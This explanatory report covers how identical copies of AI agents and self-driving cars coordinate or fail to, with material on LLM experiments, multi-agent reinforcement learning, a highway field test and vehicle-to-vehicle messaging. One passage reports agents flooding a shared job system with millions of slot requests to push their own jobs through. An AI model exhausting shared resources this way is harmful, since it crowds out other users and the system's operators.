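Anthropic found a different kind of failure in a repeated dilemma whose players could communicate. All the agents it tested settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. A surprise defection pays $5 only while the other player is still cooperating. When one copy decides to defect, the others are likely to decide the same, so nobody gets the $5. Similarity kept these agents out of the mixed outcomes, as Hofstadter would have predicted, but whether they all cooperated or all defected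 depended on their policy.

Copies of a language model may also fail to act alike when they need to. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, or can give up 5 points to remove a wall and let the partner see the animal. Without an agreed code, removing the wall is the best choice.

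GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical instance, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals, which gave its partner no information. It acted as if the two instances shared an obvious code, but they had none. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat" and could coordinate with itself. A copy can use its own habits to predict its partner only if those habits are stable.

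More reasoning doesn't reliably produce such stability. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that models from the same family matched one another's answers more often than models from different families, but that longer reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose an answer by its position, such as the first on the list. This method fails if two copies see the list in different orders.

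### Why identical copies cannot separate

Copies can fail completely at a task that requires them to act differently, because they are identical. On the symmetrical narrow road, two cars without randomness take the same first action. Both then observe the same result, so they take the same next action. This repeats at every step, and they never separate.

In *LoopBench* (2025), each agent in a ring picks one of two colours and tries to differ from its neighbours. If all of them start red and follow the rule "switch when you match your neighbours", the whole ring alternates between blue and red forever.

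Sending messages does not remove the problem. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied networks of identical processors, including ones that must elect a leader. In a ring where every processor runs the same deterministic program from the same starting state, each one sends and receives the same messages at every step. If one declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same time.

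Something must therefore distinguish the copies, such as a serial number. Copies without serial numbers can each draw a number at random and compare results, drawing again if they tie. Copies that cannot communicate have to use a rule or a random draw to choose their actions directly.

### Random choice and the El Farol problem

On the narrow road, two cars choosing at random do best when each goes with probability 1/2, and even then they succeed only half the time. If they can keep trying, they will fail ten times in a row only once in 1,024 cases. Retrying is good enough for a standoff, but it doesn't help in an emergency that allows only one attempt.

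If exactly one of N copies should act, and each acts independently with probability p, the probability of success is Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, which is highest at p = 1/N. In an example by Hofstadter, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to twenty people, but pays only if exactly one of them sends a telegram. The best common policy is to send a telegram with probability 1/20, which succeeds about 38% of the time. The theorem of Kundu and colleagues gives no better policy, because it covers only strategies that all the players share.

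Separating many copies in one attempt is harder still. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, calculate the highest probability that N copies with the same random policy will choose N different places out of K:

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

For two copies and two places, this chance is again one half. It falls to 9.4% for four copies and four places, and to about 0.04% for ten and ten. Spare places raise it considerably. Ten copies choosing among a hundred places all pick different ones 63% of the time. Choosing the same place is easier, since a policy that always picks place 1 succeeds every time.

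Often the copies can share a place as long as it doesn't get too crowded. In the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol problem, N people decide independently whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if at most C of them turn up. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because everyone goes if they all expect a quiet evening and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd.

Suppose 1,000 robotaxis share 200 charging places and cannot tell how many others are on their way. If the policy is deterministic and all the cars have the same information, either all 1,000 go or none do. If each goes with a probability of 20% (200/1,000), about 200 arrive, give or take 13. Too many arrive almost half the time, but usually by only a few. Lowering the probability to 17.5% means too many arrive only about 2% of the time, but leaves around 25 places empty on average. Serial numbers work better still, because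 the cars can follow a rota, with numbers 1 to 200 going first and 201 to 400 next. Every place is then full and no car queues, as long as the numbers are unique and all the cars know the rota.

### Language models asked to differ

Compared with people, language models are good at matching one another and poor at differing. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave 16 models and 301 people open requests such as naming any city in the world. Some only had to give a valid answer. The researchers promised others a reward for matching a partner, or for differing from one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer:

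| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for either | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity in the first row "primary monoculture" and the adjustment to the rewards "strategic monoculture". The models adjusted in the right direction, and their written reasoning often included the right idea of choosing something obscure. But two copies still chose the same thing more than a quarter of the time. Telling a model that its partner was a copy reduced that rate by only about two percentage points.

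Making the models choose words more randomly reduced agreement between copies, both when they should differ and when they should match. Having each copy list up to a hundred valid answers and then pick one at random worked better. Two copies that did this agreed 12% of the time. The models could therefore produce many different answers but did not spread their choices well among them.

Sinishaw and colleagues found a similar weakness in games that reward players for choosing differently from each other. Several small models scored below −0.5 on a scale where −1 is the worst result, although they did well in games where both players benefited from making the same choice.

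The agents in Anthropic's experiments had far more freedom and still converged. Of 30 agents building a game, 18 chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop", so at least 35% of the possible pairs (153 of 435) agreed on a name, even though the agents could have picked almost any name. In other experiments, several agents titled their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", and more than half of a group told to make something impressive built either a compiler or a program that renders images by tracing light rays. The agents in that group could talk to each other, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

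Copies that act alike can also exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs through, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Requesting more often makes sense for one agent, but it stops working when every agent does it. Waiting a random time after each refusal would have spread the requests out. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on such rules.

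Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested language models on the El Farol problem with three or four agents (N) and one or two places (C). Groups of larger models exceeded the capacity in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents choosing at random with probability C/N would exceed it in about 26 to 31% of rounds. The comparison between model sizes is weak because the runs differed in other ways too.

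The random benchmark is also strict, because Mori and Johnson rewarded each agent for its own successes. With three agents and one place, self-interested players who all choose at random would settle on going half the time, and too many would go in half the rounds. The smaller models therefore performed close to how self-interested players would, while the larger ones did worse.

Stronger reasoning can also narrow a search that agents are supposed to divide. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026), agents with more reasoning crowded onto the most informative paths and explored fewer of the others, although each, working alone, was at least as likely to complete the search as an agent with less reasoning.

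### Identifiers and supplied random numbers

Identifiers and random draws should solve these problems, but only if the copies use them properly. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports the most detailed test. Four agents running the same model each chose, without communicating, whether to participate in an unspecified activity. Their common goal was to minimise the loss (f − q)², where f is the share that participates and q is a target of 1/3.

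If each agent participates independently with probability p, the expected loss is

p(1 − p)/4 + (p − q)².

The first term comes from chance variation and the second from any difference between p and the target. With p = 1/3 the loss is 1/18, or about 0.056. Exactly one participant would give a loss of only 0.007, so 0.056 is a reference point rather than the best possible result. The loss is 0.111 if nobody participates and 0.444 if all four do.

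Each agent also saw an identifier, a random number written in 32 characters. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to participate if their identifier fell in the lowest third of the possible range, though nobody had told them to use it. When every agent had a different identifier, this worked well, and losses were close to those of independent choice.

The researchers then gave all four agents the same identifier. On average the agents still participated about a third of the time, but 91% of the Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. The loss rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, worse than if no agent had ever participated. These groups were behaving almost like a single agent, since four agents that always made the same choice and participated a third of the time would have an expected loss of 0.222.

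Identical instructions alone were not enough to produce this effect. When the copies had no shared number or other identifier to coordinate on, only 39% of Sol's groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected by chance at its rate of participation.

Different identifiers also failed if they began with the same timestamp. A common format starts with the time of creation, counted in milliseconds since 1970, in a field with room for almost 9,000 years, so identifiers created today are only about 1/157 of the maximum. That put every agent in the lowest third, and 95% of Sol's agents and 93% of Gemini's participated, with losses of 0.385 and 0.368. The main problem here was the average rate of participation, whereas with the shared identifier it was the correlation between agents.

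Telling the agents to participate at random, with probability 1/3 and independently of one another, helped only partly. Sol groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous 61% of the time, and Gemini groups 69%. Giving each agent its own random number worked much better. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and a third model, GPT-6 Luna, participated exactly when that number was below 1/3. In a separate task, four models had to select about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. They followed a supplied random number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases, but selected no requests when they had neither a random number nor an identifier.

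These were groups of four with an artificial task, and 21 of the 89 predictions that Ezaki and colleagues had fixed in advance failed, so the exact rules may not carry over to other settings. A simpler practical lesson will probably hold up better. Ordinary software should generate a separate random number for each copy, since a model can act on a random number much more reliably than it can produce one.

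Copies can also use external randomness to resolve conflicts gradually. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), each copy sees only its own state and its neighbours', and can roll an external die whose odds it sets. On a grid of 81 copies, conflicts sometimes increased but eventually fell to zero in both runs, and the copies stopped rolling.

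Random draws cannot reduce a group of four's loss to 0.007, because that requires exactly one participant every time. The copies need different roles and a shared rule for using them to achieve this. Ezaki and colleagues also tried numbering the agents from 1 to 4. Sol's agents participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups respectively, so numbering them made them behave differently but did not divide the task sensibly.

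Yuan and colleagues found the same problem with names. Two copies had to collect eight balls and failed whenever they reached for the same one. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because neither name indicated which balls each copy should collect. With randomness off, the pair never completed the task. Having each copy predict what the other would do helped, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the two had to separate.

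The researchers then had each copy use what both could see to work out a division of labour for the whole team, and take the part that matched its role. This raised the success rate from 71.1% to 99.6% across tasks that required the copies to separate, converge or do both. Being identical now helped, because copies that reason alike tend to arrive at the same division.

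## Training one policy that every copy runs

Training can build a division of labour into the policy that all the copies share, so that they don't have to work one out on the spot. An engineer can write a rule such as "the car heading uphill goes first", but a fleet can also learn one by trial and error. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in a shared environment and receive numerical rewards, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

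### The decision problem

The standard model of a team whose members each see only part of the situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the formal definition that *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?* (2023) uses, it has these parts (some symbols differ here):

- n agents, which here are the copies;
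- a set S of states, where a state s describes everything relevant about the world, such as the slope of a road and the positions of both cars on it;
- a set A of actions open to each copy;
- P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), the probability that the joint action turns state s into state s′;
- r(s, a₁, …, aₙ), a single reward for the whole team;
- a set Ω of possible observations, and a rule O that determines which one each copy receives;
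- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Copy i observes only its context cᵢ, not s itself. The context here includes the copy's own past actions, and the copy draws its next action from the probabilities π(aᵢ | cᵢ). Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the subscripts count time steps.

*A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) explains that a Dec-POMDP differs from a more general model in that its agents share one reward instead of each having their own. A Dec-POMDP is therefore a common-payoff game played over time. It suits two robotaxis with one owner, but not copies that work for rival customers.

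### What the trainer sees and what each copy sees

The definition allows each agent to have its own policy. With parameter sharing, all the agents use one network with the same parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each copy gathers its own experience, and the trainer pools it all to update the network.

Sharing one policy also makes the search much smaller. Suppose a car can meet ten situations and has two possible actions in each. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, deterministic policies. Five cars with separate policies have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, while five that share a policy still have only 1,024 options.

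The trainer can also use information that no copy will have later. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) counts any such information, including the other agents' policies and estimates of how well the whole team will do. A common version uses two networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ), the total discounted reward the team can expect after taking a given joint action in state s. With a shared policy, training goes like this:

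1. In a simulator, each copy chooses an action using only its own context.
2. The simulator records the full state, all the actions and the team's reward.
3. The trainer adjusts the critic so that its estimates better match the rewards that followed.
4. The trainer uses those estimates to make good actions more likely in the contexts where copies took them, and applies all the changes to the one actor.
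5. When training ends, the developer installs the actor in every car and leaves out the critic.

On the narrow road, the critic's input during training includes both cars, the slope and both chosen actions. After training, car A has only its own sensor readings and any messages it receives. The critic can help the actor learn the uphill rule, but the cars can't follow that rule if they can't sense the slope, however much information the critic had.

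*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, calls this the dominant approach in current research. It warns that training still depends on central infrastructure, which may not be feasible where privacy matters. That should be less of a problem for a company that owns its whole fleet than for several carmakers that would have to pool their data.

### Which copy earned the reward

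A team reward measures how well the copies did together but not how much each one contributed. In a large fleet, one copy may act correctly while others make mistakes, and training on the team's score alone will then discourage the correct action.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced a remedy called COMA. It compares what the team achieved with what it could have expected if one copy had chosen afresh while all the others did the same as before. Copy i's credit is

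Dᵢ = Q(s, a₁, …, aᵢ, …, aₙ) − Σₓ π(x | cᵢ) · Q(s, a₁, …, x, …, aₙ),

where x runs through every action copy i could have taken. The sum is the counterfactual baseline.

The narrow road is an example, with the invented payoffs used earlier for a single owner. The team loses 30 minutes if both cars go, 20 if both wait, and 1 if one goes and the other waits. Suppose that, partway through training, the policy has begun to favour the uphill rule. Car A, heading uphill, goes with 80% probability, and car B, heading downhill, with 20%.

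This time both go, and the team scores −30. Its average score at this stage is −8.68, so a trainer that compared the two figures would penalize both cars by 21.32, even though A did what the emerging rule requires. COMA calculates a separate credit for each car. Given that B went, A's options were worth 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−1) = −24.2 on average, so A's credit is −30 + 24.2 = −5.8. Given that A went, B's options were worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × (−1) = −6.8 on average, so B's credit is −30 + 6.8 = −23.2, a penalty four times as large as A's.

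| What happened | How often | Team reward | A's credit | B's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits | 64% | −1 | +3.8 | +5.8 |
| Both go | 16% | −30 | −5.8 | −23.2 |
| Both wait | 16% | −20 | −15.2 | −3.8 |
| A waits, B goes | 4% | −1 | +23.2 | +15.2 |

In the last row, both cars get a lot of credit for breaking the uphill rule, because each did the right thing given what the other did. But this outcome is rare, so training still strengthens the rule. Averaged over what B does, A gets +1.9 for going and −7.5 for waiting. Averaged over what A does, B gets +3.9 for waiting and −15.5 for going.

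An older method, the difference reward, compares the result with what would have happened if the copy had taken a fixed default action. If the default is to wait, both cars get −30 − (−1) = −29 when both go, so their rewards no longer differ.

COMA's baseline requires a finite list of actions, but a car can accelerate at any rate within a range. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) returns to using a default action for continuous actions like this, but lets that default change during training.

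In its original tests on battles in the computer game StarCraft, COMA learned faster than similar methods and reached better final performance. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* warned that central critics become harder to train as the number of agents grows, which matters for a fleet of thousands.

### Why retraining a single copy cannot help

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that if a shared policy has stopped improving because training has reached a local optimum, giving one car its own policy can't help.

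Their theorem is that in common-payoff games with interchangeable players, every local optimum among symmetric strategies is a Nash equilibrium. A set of strategies is symmetric if interchangeable players all use the same one. It is a local optimum among symmetric strategies if no small change that they all make together raises the payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, however large the change.

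The proof starts by assuming the opposite, that one copy could raise the team's expected payoff by switching to some action x. Suppose all n copies independently switch to x with a tiny probability ε and otherwise follow the original policy. The chance that exactly one copy switches is about nε, and in that case the team gains on average. The chance that two or more switch is at most n(n − 1)ε²/2. With two copies and ε = 1%, exactly one switches 1.98% of the time and both switch 0.01% of the time. Multiple switches might lower the payoff, but ε² shrinks much faster than ε, so the expected gain outweighs any expected loss when ε is small enough. The small shared change would therefore raise the payoff, which contradicts the assumption that the policy was a local optimum.

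The result covers only changes made by one copy at a time. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same group. The best shared policy is for each taxi to choose by coin toss, which earns 1.5 on average. As long as one taxi tosses a coin, nothing the other does can change that average. But if one taxi chooses the home group with 60% probability and the other chooses the work group with 60% probability, the average rises to 1.52. If they always serve different groups, it reaches 2.

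Emmons and colleagues study policies that are locally optimal when every copy must run the same one. They show that, except in certain degenerate games, such a policy must be deterministic to remain locally optimal when copies can change their policies together in different ways. In small games with random payoffs, the best shared policy they found was random, and therefore unstable under such changes, in 36 to 60% of cases. In games designed to reward everyone for choosing the same action, it was always stable.

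A stable policy may still earn less than the copies could by taking different roles. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c. Robots with a shared policy that randomised between b and c would produce the second pattern at most 39% of the time, so they do better by all choosing a.

The theorem means that a fleet's owner can improve on a well-trained policy only by changing at least two copies. It doesn't guarantee that a partly installed update is harmless, because such an update changes many copies at once. It also may not apply directly to a car that draws its acceleration from a bell curve, since the proof requires moving a little probability onto a single action.

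### Private conventions and unfamiliar partners

A policy that works perfectly with its own copies can fail with other policies. Training a policy with copies of itself, called self-play, often produces conventions that work only because both sides learned them together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. One training run may arbitrarily settle on left and another on right. Each robot then avoids collisions with its own copies, but robots from the two runs may swerve into each other.

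*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) modified self-play to prepare agents for zero-shot coordination, which means working with an independently trained partner without practicing together. Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play will settle on one of the 1-point levers. If chance decides which, two players from separate training runs will match one time in nine and score 0.11 points on average.

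Other-play randomly relabels equivalent parts of the game for one partner during training. As a result, a player that chooses one of the nine equal levers matches its partner only one time in nine, so both players learn to choose the tenth lever, which reliably earns 0.9.

Researchers have since developed other ways to get the same effect. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) builds the game's symmetries into the network, so it must treat equivalent situations alike. The method can also improve a policy that is already trained, and it beat earlier methods on Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends on hints. Another approach trains agents to interpret a partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so that an action conveys only what it directly reveals. In the cat-and-dog game that language models played with their copies, this training would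 favour removing the wall over signalling with the light.

Removing arbitrary conventions doesn't always leave a single best policy. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* therefore adds a rule for breaking ties between equally good policies. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses ties in the situation itself, where several objects look equally suitable, and uses what both agents are paying attention to to choose between them.

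These methods have a serious drawback on public roads. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents trained to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners who use them, and human drivers use many. Pulling over to the right for an ambulance is an arbitrary convention, like the robots' swerve, but a car has to follow it where everyone else does. A driving fleet needs to follow public conventions without inventing private ones. Before installing each new version, its developer can check for private conventions by simulating that version alongside the old one, other companies' software and realistic human drivers.

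### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers tested learned controllers in 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville during the morning rush hour. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls it the largest field test of automated vehicles aimed at smoothing traffic. The controllers were meant to reduce stop-and-go waves, which form when one driver brakes, the next brakes harder, and the slowdown travels backwards along the road. A car that leaves a larger gap and keeps a steadier speed can absorb some of the slowdown.

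Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe a two-layer system for 100 cars. A central server combined commercial traffic data, which were about three minutes old, with reports that each car sent every second. It then sent the cars target speeds over the mobile network. In 97 of the cars, a learned policy chose a cruise-control speed and one of three following distances, based on the target speed, the car's own speed, its cruise-control settings and whether a vehicle was close ahead. An onboard computer then electronically pressed the cruise-control buttons. Human drivers steered, and the manufacturer's cruise control kept its own safety functions.

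The policy ran in many cars, but the researchers didn't train those cars as a team. The subtitle of *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes the work as scaling up single-agent algorithms. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues describe training a closely related controller. In their simulation, a lead car replayed a real drive on Interstate 24, followed by one learning car and 24 simulated human drivers. The reward penalised the fuel use of all 25 following cars, hard acceleration by the learning car, and gaps that were too small or too large. As in centralised training, a second network that helped train the policy had extra information, including the distance travelled and fuel burned so far.

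In simulations with 200 vehicles, 4% of them automated, this controller improved overall fuel economy by 6 to 15% on six recorded drives when other vehicles could change lanes. The largest improvement came with a 5% reduction in traffic flow.

Conditions were harder to control on the road than in the simulator. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) reports that the cars drove 22,752 miles over five days. At most 58 had their controllers active at once in the traffic heading into Nashville. On the last day, the test cars made up about 2.7 to 3.6% of traffic in the three lanes they used. The researchers also installed dozens of software versions during the week, so the fleet did not run a single, unchanging policy.

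Lee and colleagues give no overall figure for fuel saved. They describe one traffic wave that shrank as two cars with active controllers passed through it, grew as four cars with inactive controllers passed through, and shrank again when more cars with active controllers arrived. Controllers were active 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% of the time on 17 November. A large patch of high fuel use on the first day coincided with a cluster of inactive controllers, and nothing similar appeared on the second. These results are encouraging, but traffic varies from day to day, and a few episodes aren't enough to determine how much fuel the controllers saved.

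*Traffic Smoothing Using Explicit Local Controllers* (2025) reports that a single automated car steadied rush-hour traffic during the same test. However, that car used an explicitly designed controller, so the result is stronger evidence for traffic smoothing than for learned policies.

Researchers have since used multi-agent learning on the same interstate to set variable speed limits rather than to drive cars. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) assesses such a system using 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of road. The cameras track individual vehicles, so the researchers can study how well the system warns drivers in advance.

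For cars, Lichtlé and colleagues suggest multi-agent training as a next step, because it could make a controller more robust to other automated cars and might let the cars cooperate. They left this largely untested in their own simulations. Even when one vehicle in ten was automated, there were nine simulated human drivers between each automated car and the next, so no copy started out directly behind another.

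## Messages between vehicles and the joint avoidance of collisions

Two copies driving close together can exchange messages as well as watch each other. Messages matter most when a car brakes suddenly, because the cars behind may have less than a second to respond.

### What vehicles can tell one another

The simplest message is a status broadcast. The American version, the Basic Safety Message, contains a car's speed, heading, brake status and other basic data. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2023), its main advantage over cameras and other sensors is that radio signals can pass around corners and obstacles. The standard rate is ten broadcasts a second. European cars send a similar message one to ten times a second, depending on how quickly their movement is changing.

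A hazard warning is a repeated message that reports an event, such as emergency braking. Volkswagen already sells cars with this function, called Car2X. It warns drivers about hazards they may not yet see, such as a broken-down vehicle after a blind curve, according to Neacsu's *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*. CleanTechnica's *A milestone for greater road safety* (2025) gives its range as up to 800 metres.

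Cars can also share sensor data, usually as a list of the objects they have detected, including pedestrians and older cars that have no radio. The European standard again allows one to ten messages a second.

The most demanding exchange is a negotiation, in which one car proposes a manoeuvre and others accept or refuse. If each car transmits every 0.1 seconds, a proposal and a reply can take 0.2 seconds even when both arrive at the first attempt. Such negotiation is mostly still planned. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecommunications companies, expects automated vehicles to negotiate manoeuvres eventually but says that higher levels of automation will take time.

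### How many cars have the radios

Two incompatible radio technologies have competed to carry messages between vehicles. DSRC is related to Wi-Fi, while C-V2X comes from mobile phone technology but can link cars without a phone mast.

No US rule requires new cars to have DSRC or C-V2X, two radio technologies for sending messages between vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended requiring such technology, and the road safety regulator proposed a requirement in 2017. The regulator withdrew the proposal in November 2023, citing the arrival of C-V2X and changes to the radio band. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had kept only 30 of the band's 75 megahertz for vehicles and ordered a move to C-V2X. Under FCC rules, DSRC operations must end on 14 December 2026.

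The U.S. Department of Transportation's 2024 plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, set voluntary goals. One was to have roadside equipment on 20% of the National Highway System by 2028, according to LAist's *U.S. presses the reset button on technology that lets cars talk*. The government paused the plan in 2025, 5GAA reports.

The EU has no requirement either, but more cars there have the equipment. A Toyota engineer quoted by Traffic Technology Today said Europe has about 3,000 roadside units and 2.5 million equipped cars, which is roughly one car in a hundred. Carmakers may have more reason to install radios when Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, updates its tests in 2029 and 2032. Europe has not yet decided how the two radio technologies will coexist.

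China is closer to a mandate than the US or the EU. *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？* (范, 2026) reports that a draft national standard published in July 2026 would require C-V2X in new commercial coaches and lorries 25 months after it takes effect. An unnamed industry source told 范 that work had begun on a broader mandatory standard. 范 also reports that India plans to require C-V2X in all motor vehicles from October 2028. In the first half of 2026, 344,000 passenger cars delivered to Chinese buyers had C-V2X as standard equipment, or 4.03% of the total. Even if 4.03% of all cars on the road had it, three random cars in a line would all have it only about once in 15,000 cases.

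A robotaxi fleet can avoid this problem among its own cars because its owner chooses the equipment. Robotaxi companies publish little about whether their cars send messages directly to one another. 5GAA, which visited operators in Shanghai, stresses that they depend on mobile networks and put several SIM cards in each vehicle as a safeguard. Such connections are suited to sending messages through a server, which works well for reporting a closed road but less well for emergency braking, where every extra step adds delay.

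### Three cars and one sudden stop

Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2023), in *Ethical V2X*, studied what messages could add in such an emergency. In their scenario, three automated cars drive in a line. Car 1 detects an obstacle and brakes as hard as it can. Car 3, at the back, also brakes as hard as it can once it responds. Car 2, in the middle, can choose how hard to brake.

In the first example, cars 1, 2 and 3 travel at 20, 18 and 20 metres per second (72, 65 and 72 km/h). The gaps are 12 metres in front of car 2 and 10 metres behind it. Car 1 starts braking at time zero, car 2 after 0.5 seconds and car 3 after 0.8 seconds. Cars 1 and 3 brake at 6 m/s², and car 2 can brake at up to 7 m/s².

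A car with speed v that responds after τ seconds and then brakes at rate a travels vτ + v²/2a before it stops. Measured from where car 1 began to brake, and leaving out the lengths of the cars, the stopping points are:

- car 1: 20²/12 = 33.3 metres;
- car 2: −12 + 18 × 0.5 + 18²/2a = −3 + 162/a metres;
- car 3: −22 + 20 × 0.8 + 20²/12 = 27.3 metres.

No cars collide if car 2 stops between 27.3 and 33.3 metres, which requires braking at between 4.46 and 5.34 m/s². If it brakes at its maximum of 7 m/s², it avoids car 1, but car 3 hits it at a relative speed of 5.7 m/s (about 21 km/h), which car 2 can prevent only by braking less hard.

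To compare crashes, Sidorenko and colleagues define the harm to car 1 in a collision with car 2 as

H₁ = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × Δv,

where m₁ and m₂ are the cars' masses and Δv is their relative speed just before impact. The lighter car suffers more, and the two cars' harms always add up to Δv. If cars 2 and 3 weigh the same, full braking gives each a harm of 2.9.

The same formulas show what delay costs. With car 1 and all the gaps unchanged, the results are:

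| Delay of car 2 | Delay of car 3 | Safe braking for car 2 | Impact if car 2 brakes fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 0.16 s | 3.78 to 6.75 m/s² | 3.2 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.8 s | 4.46 to 5.34 m/s² | 5.7 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.1 s | 4.46 m/s² only | 7.2 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.5 s | none | 9.4 m/s |

Car 3 travels 2 metres further for every tenth of a second of delay. If the delay exceeds 1.1 seconds, car 3 cannot stop before the point where car 1 stops, so nothing car 2 does can prevent a crash.

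Sidorenko and colleagues calculated the delays in the first row for radio warnings sent every 0.1 seconds. They chose delays long enough to leave about a 1% chance that the plan fails because a message hasn't arrived. If each attempt fails with probability f, all k attempts fail with probability fᵏ. Rounded up to whole broadcasts, both delays would be 0.2 seconds.

### When someone has to be hit

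In the second example from Sidorenko and colleagues, the gaps are only 5 and 7 metres. Car 3 now cannot stop before 37.3 metres, while car 1 still stops at 33.3, so at least one collision is certain. They found that car 3 avoids a collision if car 2 brakes at less than 4.14 m/s², and car 1 avoids one if car 2 brakes at more than 6.62 m/s². Between these values, car 2 collides with both.

This table shows what their formulas give for four choices if the cars weigh the same and car 2 keeps braking at the same rate after the first impact.

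| Car 2 brakes at | Harm to car 1 | Harm to car 2 | Harm to car 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m/s² | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 6.0 m/s² | 1.7 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| 6.7 m/s² | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 7.0 m/s² | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

The people in car 1 are best off if car 2 brakes hard, and those in car 3 are best off if it brakes gently. Car 2 takes part in every collision, so with equal masses its occupants always suffer exactly half the total harm. Minimising only their harm therefore leads to the same braking as a joint decision for all three cars, just under 4.14 m/s², where the total harm is about 4.5.

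In this example, the messages help by giving car 2 information, not by making it less selfish. If car 2 knew only about the obstacle ahead, it would brake fully, and the total harm would be 5.2. If it also knew the speed, distance and brakes of the car behind, the total would fall modestly, to 4.5. Car 2's interests can differ from the group's if the cars have different masses, because a car that hits something heavier suffers more than half the harm.

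They can also diverge if some cars count for more than others. Sidorenko and colleagues allow for this by giving each car a weight, but they leave open the ethical question of what the weights should be, and so who should bear harm.

The comparison also depends on how harm is measured. If harm grows with the square of the impact speed, as the energy of a crash does, braking just above 5.01 m/s² is about as good as the choice that was best under the original measure. Braking at that rate causes two collisions, at 1.4 and 4.3 m/s, instead of one at 4.5 m/s. Real injuries also depend on seats, belts and the direction of impact, so differences this small shouldn't decide a car's policy.

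### Is cooperation the only ethical option?

Sidorenko and colleagues conclude that automated cars must communicate to resolve ethical dilemmas involving several vehicles. They argue that car 2 can't calculate the harm of each choice without knowing the other cars' masses, brakes and speeds, and when each one brakes. Pickering, Ashman and colleagues (2018), in *Model-to-Decision Approach for Autonomous Vehicle Convoy Collision Ethics*, had already modelled a car that chooses which of three others to hit based on the expected injuries. That choice requires similar information.

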